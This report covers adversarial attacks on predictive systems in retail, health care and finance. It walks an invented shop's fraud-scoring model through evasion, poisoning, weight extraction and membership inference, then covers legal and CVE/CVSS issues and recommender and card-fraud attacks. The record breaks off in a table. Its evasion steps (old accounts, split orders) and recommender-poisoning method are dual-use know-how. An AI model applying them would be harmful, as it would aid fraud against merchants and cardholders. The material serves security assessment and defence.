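# Adversarial threats to predictive algorithms in retail, health care and other sectors, and how to assess them

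## Predictive systems and the ways they can be attacked

A predictive system is a model that turns data about a case into a score, a class or a forecast, together with the process that acts on the output. Shops use these systems to approve refunds and flag fraudulent orders, hospitals to read scans, and insurers and banks to pay claims and grant loans. Many of the people whose cases are processed gain or lose by the result, and some of them can influence the data the model receives. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this influence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on spam filters back to 2004. They date the first known corruption of training data to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms.

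The taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately. A generative model produces new text, images or other media that resemble its training data. Most predictive models learn a boundary between classes, such as honest and fraudulent orders, and report which side a new case falls on. Predictive systems still made up most industrial applications of AI when Vassilev and colleagues wrote. The two kinds can overlap, since a company may use a language model to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The distinction matters for security because a language model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's text through the same channel, so an attacker can insert their own instructions. A fraud model that reads three numbers has no instructions to override, so an attacker has to work through those numbers, the training data or the model's answers.

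### From data to action

Consider an invented online shop. A customer opens an account and within the hour orders $300 of gift cards. The shop's records of the account, the basket and the payment are the data. Software reduces them to features, which are measured properties of the case. This shop uses three, and each counts as 1 if it is true of the order and 0 if it is not. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

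fraud score = −2 + 1.5 × (new account) + 1.0 × (gift card) + 0.8 × (order above $200)

The threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another, is 0. The shop holds orders that score above 0 for staff to examine and ships the rest. The $300 order has all three features and scores 1.3, so the shop holds it.

The shop trained an algorithm on several years of past orders, each labelled honest or fraudulent, and the algorithm chose the weights that best fitted the labels. If it used logistic regression, a common method, the score can be converted into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of fraud, and 1.3 means about 79%. Later the shop learns whether the cardholder disputed the payment and uses that outcome as a label in the next round of training.

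NIST (2026) describes the same loop in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI. In one of its two cases, a model uses sensor readings to predict which machine will fail, the system issues a work order, and the model is updated according to which repairs prove necessary. In the other, a model screens résumés, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. Job applicants write their own résumés, whereas a sensor inside a company's machine is much harder for an outsider to reach. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* now uses "Predictive SI" where earlier documents used "Predictive AI".

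### Four kinds of attack

Attacks can be grouped by what the attacker changes or learns. Input manipulation, which researchers call evasion, changes only the input to a trained model. The model's weights stay the same and it computes its output correctly, but from numbers the attacker has chosen. This is called gaming when ordinary users do it after noticing what a system rewards, usually without technical tools. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes a similar attack, impersonation, in which someone finds out which guests a casino's model treats as big spenders and falsifies their own details to get the same free room.

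Poisoning changes the data or labels from which the model learns. An insider can do this directly. O'Reilly gives the example of someone with access to the training data who alters labels until the model learns to award large loans to people like themselves. An outsider can do it wherever the operator retrains on incoming cases. A fraud ring could place hundreds of small gift-card orders from new accounts at the invented shop and pay for every one. The shop would correctly label those orders honest, but the next round of training would tend to lower the weights on new accounts and gift cards. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the attacker supplies the examples but does not control the labels. Poisoning can make a model worse for everybody or alter its answers on a few chosen cases. It can also plant a backdoor, which links a trigger pattern to an output so that the attacker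 can later produce that output by adding the pattern to an input.

In model extraction, the attacker copies the model's behaviour from its outputs without changing anything. Suppose the shop's website displayed the fraud score. A test order with none of the three features would return −2. Three more orders, each with a single feature, would return −0.5, −1.0 and −1.2, and subtracting −2 from each gives the weights 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Larger models are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, so attackers build a different model that performs about as well on the same task. Attackers often use the copy to prepare another attack, since they can practise input manipulation on it without the operator seeing.

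Privacy attacks use a model's outputs to learn about the people in its training data. Membership inference, the best-known kind, establishes whether a given person's record was in that data. One widely used method works because training minimises the model's error on the training records. The attacker submits a record whose true answer they know, and if the error is smaller than the average for training records, they conclude that the record was in the training set. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, that conclusion reveals the person's diagnosis. Other privacy attacks reconstruct parts of a person's record, or estimate what share of the training set has some sensitive attribute.

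Vassilev and colleagues also classify model extraction as a privacy attack because it leaks confidential information. Extraction harms the operator, which loses a trade secret and some of its protection against fraud, while membership inference harms patients or customers who may never learn of it.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters and training data. Few outsiders have this knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which may be a score or just the decision. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and might know which features a lender computes from an application but not their weights.

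Black-box attackers, who lack access to the model's internals, can query the model repeatedly and adjust the input after each answer. They can also train a substitute model, construct a white-box attack against it and try the result on the real target. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Whether that is feasible depends on the system. A thousand calls to a cloud service may cost very little, but a thousand gift-card orders at one shop would cost money and attract attention, and most people could not submit a thousand insurance claims.

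### Getting an order past the fraud check

The buyer of the $300 gift cards, whose order scored 1.3, now splits that order into two of $150. Each order loses the 0.8 for size and scores 0.5, so the shop still holds both. Then the buyer places the same two orders from an account that is several years old. Each scores −1.0 and ships.

| Order | Calculation | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account, gift card, above $200 | −2 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 | 1.3 | Hold |
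| New account, gift card, split below $200 | −2 + 1.5 + 1.0 | 0.5 | Hold |
| Old account, gift card, split below $200 | −2 + 1.0 | −1.0 | Ship |
| Old account, gift card, above $200 | −2 + 1.0 + 0.8 | −0.2 | Ship |

The buyer needed only a guess about what makes shops suspicious and a few held orders to correct it, without any access to the model or any mathematics. The last row of the table shows that even splitting the order was unnecessary. No order from an old account can cross the threshold, because the other two weights add up to 1.8 and the sum starts at −2. Anyone who can buy, borrow or steal an old account can therefore get orders past this model until the shop changes it.

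Some real attackers work in much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on simple cropping, masking and blurring. The sample excluded pages that fooled the detector outright, so the study could have missed more sophisticated attacks.

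### Adversarial examples and the size limit ε

Laboratory research mostly concerns a more mathematical kind of manipulation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly and by an algorithm, so that a model misjudges it. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition. Let *x* be the original input, *y* its true label and *f* the model. An altered input *x′* is adversarial if

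‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*

The condition on the left keeps the change within a size limit ε (epsilon), and the one on the right requires the model's answer to be wrong. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) instead requires the output to differ from the model's output for the original. The two requirements are equivalent whenever the model judged the original correctly. The subscript *p* determines how size is measured. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) lists three measures: the sum of the changes to all features (*p* = 1), the straight-line distance (*p* = 2) and the largest change to any single feature (*p* = ∞).

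An attacker with white-box access can compute such an input. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest algorithms, calculates whether slightly raising each number in the input would increase or reduce the model's error. It then moves each number by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes repeated steps and, after each one, brings any result outside the limit back within it.

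These methods do well on images because small changes add up. A linear model might read 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and give each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A drop that large would take the fraud score from 1.3 to −0.7, yet a viewer would hardly notice a 2% change in brightness. The invented shop's model has only three features, each either 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change means a different account, a different product or an order total on the other side of $200.

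### Why the limit suits images better than tables

In an image, the size limit is meant to ensure that a person doesn't notice the change and that the picture still shows the same object. It works fairly well because all pixels mean the same kind of thing and vary smoothly within a fixed range, whereas columns in a table have different units and meanings. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which one field changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change in number of fields, but the application now describes a different applicant, whom the bank would probably be right to refuse. Some fields, such as date of birth, are outside the applicant's control. Others depend on one another. For example, total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt, and a record that breaks this rule will fail a simple check. Even a record that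 passes such checks may look odd next to the others. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that when the fast gradient sign method was run on a standard dataset called Adult, the altered records visibly departed from the original distribution.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the requirement that the altered input be close to the original. They argue that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for a change in a payment from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, and that a fraudster may have no reason to care. A change from $200 to $2,000 is obvious, but if it gets past the detector, the thief takes ten times as much. They therefore replace distance with cost. The attacker may make any feasible change whose cost stays within a budget, written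 *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where ε can now be a sum of money. In a further version, the attacker proceeds only if the gain minus the cost reaches some minimum profit. If the gift-card buyer uses a stolen payment card, pays $20 for an old account and resells the cards for $240, the attack yields $220, whatever the distance between the two orders.

The two groups disagree about whether an attack has to preserve the meaning of the record. Dyrmishi and colleagues include this among the practical considerations. Their example of the unemployed applicant shows why, since the new answer may be correct if the facts have really changed. Kireev and colleagues don't require it, because they consider any feasible and affordable change that gets the attacker the desired result a threat. They seem to have the stronger argument for payment fraud, where the buyer with the stolen card is a thief whatever the record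 contains. With a loan application or a medical claim, an assessor first has to find out whether the changed field is false or reflects a real change in the facts.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers use the word "attack" for both crimes and experiments, so any claim about attacks needs a grade. A recorded attack is one that somebody carried out in the world for their own ends. A demonstrated attack is one that researchers carried out on a live system. A laboratory attack has worked only in a research setting. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for a public catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS, sets out a nearly identical scale with the labels "realized", "demonstrated" and "feasible". MITRE's "demonstrated" label is slightly broader because it also covers demonstrations on realistic systems that aren't live.

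Attacks on email filters include examples of the upper two grades. In a recorded attack around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam classifier. In a demonstration, researchers trained a copy of the security company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real one. Vassilev and colleagues note that the demonstration led to no attack in the wild. Most clean-label methods for changing a model's answer on a few chosen cases belong to the laboratory grade, and researchers have tested them almost entirely on images.

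A grade applies only to one technique against one kind of system, so the Gmail case is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model that reads hospital scans. The lack of a recorded case is also weak reassurance, because many victims never find out that they were attacked. For example, a shop that ships a fraudulent order with a score of −1.0 will learn of the disputed payment, but may not learn that the buyer chose the account to get past the model.

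## How the attack surface differs from that of conventional software

The buyer who got gift cards past the invented shop's model did so without breaking into the shop's computers. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or learn from it. A security team listing the shop's attack surface would normally include login pages, servers, databases and software packages. A predictive system has all of these, but it also has points where ordinary business data shapes later decisions, which security reviews have traditionally given less attention. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own design reviews, therefore includes training data and its suppliers in the review and tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both.

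### From the data source to the trained model

The shop's data comes from customers, card companies and perhaps a firm that sells information about devices or email addresses. Customers can enter false information, and attackers can break into a supplier's systems. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known website. An intruder can change the figures in the website's database, and the company will go on downloading them. Encryption protects the data on its way to the company and access controls protect it in storage, but neither helps if the figures were already false when the company downloaded them.

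Outsiders can also corrupt the labels a model learns from. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo and colleagues, 2018) describes developers who take labels from image search results, ask online volunteers for them, or infer them from what users do. Marshall and colleagues mention attackers who submit antivirus software as malware so that a detector learns to block it. At the invented shop, a customer who falsely disputes a genuine purchase puts a fraud label on an honest order. Logs and a second reviewer help against a dishonest employee, but they do little about a customer whose dispute looks like any other.

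Training takes place on computers that the operator controls, and conventional security works well there. An intruder could change the training code, alter the settings or replace the finished model. Restricted permissions, code review and a version history make each of these attacks harder and easier to discover. An intruder who can only read the files still gains white-box knowledge of the model.

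Many operators download software packages and trained models from others, and a downloaded model can be dangerous in two unrelated ways. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) recommends converting such files to a safe format, which removes the hidden code. The model can also contain a backdoor, which conversion doesn't remove because it is in the weights themselves. Calo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers with full access to a finished model added a trigger without affecting its other answers. A digital signature shows that a file came from a named publisher and hasn't been changed since, but the operator still has to trust what the publisher's model learned.

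### From the feature pipeline to retraining

The feature pipeline is the software that turns raw records into the numbers the model reads. At the shop it measures the size of each order separately, so splitting an order in two can avoid triggering the feature for orders above $200. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security, legal and machine learning specialists, warn that by default most machine learning libraries process images with functions that are open to manipulation. Safer functions exist, but a model trained on images processed one way needs substantial retraining before it works with images processed another way. Conventional input validation also belongs at this stage. It can reject a negative price or an impossible date, but an order from an old account would pass.

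Anyone who sees a score the model returns learns something about its weights. The threshold is a setting, usually in a configuration file or on an administrator's screen. The highest score the shop's model can give an order is 1.3, so an employee who raised the threshold from 0 to 1.5 would release every order without changing the model. Access controls and a log of changes deal with this risk as well as they do in other software.

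Staff at the invented shop then examine the held orders. Marshall and colleagues describe attackers who generate large numbers of false alarms to overwhelm the people checking them. It helps to limit how many cases one source can submit, provided the attacker can't easily create more accounts. Finally, the outcome of each order becomes a label for the next round of training. The shop can keep earlier versions of the data and the model, and require somebody to approve a retrained model before it goes live. If it discovers an attack, it can return to a version from before the attack began.

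### A valid input and no faulty line

In a conventional attack on a website, the intruder often sends something the program should never have accepted, such as a database command typed into a search box. The programmer can fix the code so that it treats the command as plain text. A manipulated input to a predictive system, by contrast, may be well formed and come from a user who is entitled to submit it. When Tumblr began using machine learning to flag adult images in December 2018, some users added harmless, out-of-place content to their posts to get them past the filter, according to *Odyssey*, a technical report from the research organisation MITRE (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021). The report also describes a demonstration in which researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings that did not change the malware's behaviour.

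Checking a user's identity doesn't show whether their input is an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that sunglasses hinder facial recognition, but people also wear them for ordinary reasons. They use a standard definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions that lets somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An operator therefore has to decide what its policy forbids. A shop might let customers split an order to save on delivery but not to avoid a fraud check, even though the resulting two orders are the same.

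An operator who finds a weakness may have no line of code to correct. The invented shop ships a $150 gift-card order from an old account, which scores −1.0. The shop could hold that order by raising the gift-card weight above 2, but it would then hold every gift-card order. If 1,000 established customers bought gift cards in a week and ten of them were thieves, staff would have to examine 1,000 orders to find ten. The shop could instead add a feature, such as a recent password change, but it would have to collect the data, retrain the model and check that honest orders still went through.

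Larger models have the same difficulty, but less visibly. Musser and colleagues trace these models' weaknesses to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which developers find hard to predict before training. Retraining may be expensive, may reduce accuracy on unmanipulated inputs, and may not remove the weakness. Musser and colleagues expect operators to keep using some models with known weaknesses and to limit the damage by other means.

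### Training data as a kind of code

In conventional software, a programmer who wants a shop's system to stop checking gift cards can write that rule in code, and a colleague can read it before it goes live. A trained model's behaviour depends partly on its training examples, so an attacker who corrupts them can change that behaviour without permission to edit the code. An operator that reviews every code change but adds thousands of customer records to the training set unread leaves this route almost unguarded.

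Training data is only partly comparable to code. An attacker can predict what a line of code will do but can't be sure what an algorithm will learn from a training record, and one record among a million usually has little effect. Outsiders generally need to insert many records, or records with an unusual pattern that few legitimate ones share. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because no standard means of detecting it existed. Their judgement was about defences, and four years later Musser and colleagues found that attacks on AI systems had mostly taken place in research settings.

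### What the answers give away

Conventional software also leaks information, for example through detailed error messages, which programmers know not to show to strangers. Leaks are harder to prevent in predictive systems because their purpose is to give answers. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who copied online image models offered by Microsoft, IBM, Google and other companies. The copies were more than 80% accurate and cost less than $3 each.

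An explanation can reveal as much as a score. A lender that tells an applicant "your account is too new" reveals a feature its model uses and how that feature affects the result. Even a decision with no score or explanation helps an attacker who can try again, as the gift-card buyer did. The operator can round its scores, withhold them or limit the number of queries, and these measures have little effect on honest users. But a retailer can't hide whether it shipped an order, and a refused borrower or patient may have good reason to want an explanation. Query limits also don't stop an attacker who has already made a copy of the model and can test attacks on it.

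### Retraining and average accuracy

A software flaw normally remains until somebody changes the program. A predictive system that retrains on new cases changes by itself, which can help attackers or defenders. Suppose the fraud ring has placed gift-card orders and paid for them, lowering the shop's weight on new accounts from 1.5 to 0.9. A $150 gift-card order from a new account then scores −0.1 instead of 0.5, and the shop ships it. If the shop never learns that these later orders are fraudulent, it labels them honest and trains on them too, so each round strengthens the attack. If cardholders dispute the payments promptly, the disputes provide fraud labels, and retraining on them tends to raise the weight again. Musser and colleagues observe that weaknesses may not last long in frequently updated models, and that an attack or defence that works on one version may not work on the next.

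Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these risks. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 orders a month and its model classifies 99% of them correctly. A thief who gets another 50 orders of $300 past the model takes $15,000 and lowers its accuracy to 98.95%, a drop that could easily be seasonal. Calo and colleagues give a medical example, a program that labels every patient healthy. It would be very accurate for a rare disease but never find a case. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because accuracy doesn't fall at all on test data without the trigger.

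### The ordinary break-in

An attacker who wants to read the records or change the model will often find a conventional break-in easier than the methods studied in adversarial machine learning. A stolen staff password may let an intruder release any held order. A storage folder left open to the internet exposes whole patient records, while membership inference gives one uncertain answer about one person at a time. A compromised software package running in the training environment can alter anything it can reach there. Marshall and colleagues warn that failures of traditional security help make the newer attacks possible. Vassilev and colleagues note that the harm from an attack may depend on weaknesses in both the model and the infrastructure around it.

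The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software and hardware weakness, had 944 entries in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (2026) selects 17 of them as relevant to AI. Thirteen of these are general software weaknesses, such as a missing permission check or the unsafe loading of files. Of the four specific to AI, three concern generative models. The fourth, CWE-1039, covers inputs that cause a recognition system to misclassify them. Its examples are images and audio, so it does not clearly fit a fraud model that uses tabular data, and none of the four describes poisoning.

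MITRE says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from common software weaknesses. Neither MITRE nor Marshall and colleagues count incidents, so the claim that a break-in is easier is based on comparing the effort involved. Whether it is easier also depends on who the attacker is. A customer who wants one refund doesn't need access to the shop's servers and may find it far easier to choose the right words on the refund form than to steal a password.

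### Identifiers, severity scores and deadlines

Software security relies on a shared record of known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each one a public number, so that suppliers, customers and security staff can refer to the same flaw. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that a CVE number usually belongs to particular versions of a product. A scanner identifies the version on a computer and looks up its known flaws. This works for the software libraries that a predictive system uses, such as Google's TensorFlow, which had a memory error recorded as CVE-2018-10055. A scan doesn't reveal what a model has learned, so a clean result is no evidence that a fraud model resists manipulation.

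Learned weaknesses have occasionally been recorded publicly. The demonstration against Proofpoint's email filter received the number CVE-2019-20634, and Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it as the first exploited vulnerability in a machine learning system to enter the US National Vulnerability Database. CERT, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, has published a broader note stating that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification. The note covers so many products that individual operators cannot learn from it what to repair. A CVE number for one set of weights is so specific that it may be out of date after the next retraining.

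NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should almost always go to the software around a model. It says a model that misjudges a manipulated input is still working as designed, and that the fault is in the application that exposed it without access control or monitoring. Its only exception is a file of weights that somebody has deliberately backdoored, because other users can identify that file and stop using it. NVIDIA supplies both models and the software that runs them, so it has an interest in which of them is blamed. The CVE programme's working group on AI lends this view some support, as it told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models. Musser and colleagues were more hopeful and thought the existing processes broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities.

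NVIDIA's argument is stronger for model extraction than for input manipulation. An application that displays exact scores can stop displaying them, and CVE numbers are meant for announcing discrete fixes like this. With input manipulation, such as a gift-card order placed from an old account, the application may have nothing to detect. CVE numbers are also of little use for a model that one company built for itself, because no other company needs the warning. An assessor of such a model can use CVE numbers for its software packages, but will need a separate register for weaknesses in what the model has learned, listing the model version, the manipulation and the measured success rate.

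Severity scores raise a different problem. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (2024) sets out the two parts of version 3.1, still the most widely used:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

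The first four values describe the attacker's route to the system (AV), the difficulty of the attack (AC), the privileges it needs (PR) and whether another user has to do something (UI). The other three measure the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). A flaw with no impact scores 0. Otherwise, when the damage stays within the flawed component, the official standard adds the two results, caps the total at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. The paper also multiplies this total by 1.08, which the standard does only when the damage spreads to other components.

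Anyone with internet access can place the $150 gift-card order from an old account, without special privileges or another user's help, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The order doesn't expose secret data or stop the service, so the assessor only has to choose a value for integrity.

| Assessor's view of the damage | Value of I | Impact | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
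| None, because the model calculated correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited, because some decisions are wrong | 0.22 | 1.41 | 5.3 (medium) |
| Serious, because the attacker controls the decision | 0.56 | 3.60 | 7.5 (high) |

All three views are defensible, but they produce ratings for the same weakness that range from harmless to high. The base score also omits how often the manipulation works and how much each wrong decision costs, both of which an operator needs to know to decide what to fix. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* criticises CVSS for inconsistent scoring between organisations and for relying on manual updates as conditions change. The paper is about language models, but both criticisms apply at least as strongly to a fraud model that retrains every week.

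A patch deadline works only if a repair exists and somebody can tell when it is complete. US federal rules may require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, but Spring and colleagues explain that "known" usually means listed in the national database, which includes only flaws with CVE numbers. A learned weakness without a number therefore has no deadline under such a rule. An operator that sets its own deadline has to define completion as a rate, for example that the manipulation succeeds in fewer than 2% of attempts and that no more than a stated number of honest orders are held up.

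Software repair is becoming faster. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the growing number of software flaws that AI tools discover. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said there that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it, and that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes. His advice to fix first suits patches that take little work, but is much less suited to weaknesses a model has learned, because retraining may be very expensive and make the model worse for honest users. The operator therefore has good reason to find out first whether anyone can profit from the flaw.

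### Whether a misleading input is unauthorised access

Lawyers have examined this question mainly under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One provision forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Another forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by transmitting information or commands.

Siva Kumar and colleagues applied both provisions to a legitimate user who sends manipulated inputs to an online image recognition service. They concluded that the user is unlikely to violate either, because the user bypasses no barrier and destroys or corrupts no data. They were less sure about model extraction, since a service's terms may forbid reverse engineering and some US appeal courts at the time treated a breach of such terms as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court rejected that broad reading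 in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. It held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive alone is not enough. The court did not decide whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can, so some doubt about extraction remains.

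The provision on damage is less settled. Musser and colleagues stress that the law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Engineers routinely describe input manipulation as a violation of integrity, as do Winder and colleagues. Siva Kumar and colleagues read the legal term more narrowly and look for corrupted files or a less usable system. Poisoning fits the definition more easily than input manipulation because it changes the model itself, although the attacker may have sent only real orders.

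A gift-card buyer who orders from their own account is probably not committing unauthorised access, but one who logs in to a stolen account very probably is. Paying with a stolen card is fraud whichever account is used, and so is lying on a loan application or an insurance claim to get money. Musser and colleagues think that other laws probably already cover malicious attacks on AI systems, and they advise against a new anti-hacking offence because it could easily be too broad. These analyses concern the United States, and other countries define unauthorised access in their own terms.

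An assessor testing a supplier's live model is subject to the same statute, and written permission removes most of the risk. Some companies grant it in advance through a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for such reports, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. The assessor will therefore have to ask most suppliers whether permission to look for software flaws also covers deliberately misleading the model.

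## Which retail systems are exposed to manipulated inputs

A retail system's exposure to manipulation depends on which inputs an outsider controls, how much the outsider gains from a wrong answer, how easily they can try again and how soon the retailer learns the correct answer. Police and regulators have documented some kinds of manipulation in detail, while others have appeared only in experiments on public datasets.

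### Review ranking and product recommendation

A review-ranking model predicts which reviews shoppers will find helpful, or which are fake. A recommender predicts which products a shopper will click on or buy. Both are trained on ratings, review text, votes, views and purchases, which anyone with an account can supply. A seller gains sales if its own product ranks higher or a rival's ranks lower, and it can easily open new accounts and watch its ranking change. The marketplace may never learn that a particular review was false, because honest buyers also disagree about products.

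Fake reviews are a documented form of attack. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the skincare company Sunday Riley of having staff review its products under false identities on the retailer Sephora's website. According to the complaint, the company also told staff to "dislike" negative reviews, since enough dislikes would get a review removed. This manipulated the site's moderation as well as its ratings. In 2023 the supplement maker Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000 to settle FTC charges over its Amazon listings. The FTC said the company had grouped new products with established ones as if they were variations of the same item, so that the new products displayed the older ones' ratings, reviews and best-seller badges without any need for fake reviews.

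Sellers can also fake pictures. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes Chinese sellers who use AI-generated images to suppress negative reviews. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a regulator's complaint.

Researchers have designed more elaborate attacks, in which an algorithm chooses what each fake account should view or buy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommenders documented no practical ones in the wild. That finding applies only to these optimised attacks, because ordinary fake reviews also corrupt the data a recommender learns from and are well documented.

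*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*, from 2017, demonstrates an attack on a common kind of recommender, which suggests items that the same people tend to view. The researchers worked out which items to pair with their target and how many fake joint visits to make for each pair, then tried the method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The result shows that such attacks have worked on live recommenders, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work today, because these services have had years to change.

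For a measured success rate one has to go to the laboratory. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, studied how few fake accounts an attacker needs. Earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. Their attacker doesn't know the recommender's design or settings but holds part of its training data, for example an old public dataset of reviews. The attack has four steps:

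1. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on the available data.
2. Using the substitute, the attacker looks for a "trigger" product that is easier to promote to the intended audience than the target product.
3. The attacker creates fake accounts whose histories contain both products, so that the recommender learns to associate them.
4. An algorithm adjusts the rest of each fake history to reduce a combined error, *L* = α*L*(target) + (1 − α)*L*(trigger). With α at 0.5, promoting either product counts equally.

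On Amazon book data with 21,965 users, the attacker was allowed ten fake accounts, equal to 0.1% of the users in the training portion. Before the attack, none of the intended audience had the target book among their top 20 recommendations. Afterwards 1.14% did, or 0.38% when the attacker used only five accounts. An earlier method reached nobody with ten accounts. The book results are all multiples of about 0.095%, which would fit a test group of about 1,050 people, of whom 12 saw the book after the larger attack and four after the smaller one. On film ratings, where 5.4% of the audience already saw the target, the larger attack raised the share only to 6.5%.

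Mao and colleagues say they measured the effect of the fake data, not a complete attack on a working platform. They left out the cost of registering accounts and most of the checks a platform uses to detect bots and linked accounts. They also counted recommendations rather than sales, so a seller or an assessor can't tell from the study whether ten accounts would earn more than they cost.

Two other methods make an attack easier to retry or harder to spot. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a laboratory attack in which fake accounts read the recommendations the system shows them and adjust their behaviour over several rounds, so the attacker gets feedback without special access. Jajodia and colleagues describe tampering with unencrypted web pages on their way to real shoppers, whose browsers then visit items the attacker has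 chosen. These visits come from genuine accounts, so a platform looking for fake ones would miss them. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) built a formal risk ranking for a review-scoring system, an e-commerce feedback model.

### Payment-fraud scoring

A payment-fraud model predicts whether the cardholder authorised a purchase. The buyer chooses the amount, the goods, the time and the delivery address, and can often change the apparent device or email address. The card's history and the shop's record of earlier transactions are much harder to alter. A successful thief gets goods or gift cards. The thief learns within seconds whether the purchase was approved, but the shop may wait weeks for the cardholder to dispute the charge.

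Card testing is a documented attack that exploits the quick approval or refusal of a card payment. A thief with a list of stolen or guessed card numbers tries them on small purchases, and each approval identifies a working card to use or sell elsewhere. Visa put the resulting fraud at $1.1 billion a year in 2024, when it was launching a product for scoring such attempts and so had a commercial interest in the figure. Some cardholders overlook the small charge, and the shop then trains its fraud model on the test purchase as if it were legitimate.

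Experiments have gone further and tried to learn the model's weak points. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that a card thief, unlike somebody probing an image model, cannot practise, because every attempt is a real payment and a refusal may block the card. The thief therefore has to balance trying new patterns against repeating those that have worked.

Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. It divides a transaction's features into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but cannot change, and those hidden from the thief, such as the card's spending history. For each attempt, the software receives the known features and picks values for the controllable ones. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, then updates its strategy. It starts with no data and no access to the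 model. The target combined a trained model with a rule that refused any payment containing extreme values.

Lunghi and colleagues ran 4,000 attempts against a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a neural network. Both models were 89% accurate on synthetic transactions. In the hardest setting, the attacker could change only the details of the transaction, not the features drawn from the customer's or payment terminal's history.

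| Target model | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack success, first 300 attempts | Attack success, all 4,000 attempts |
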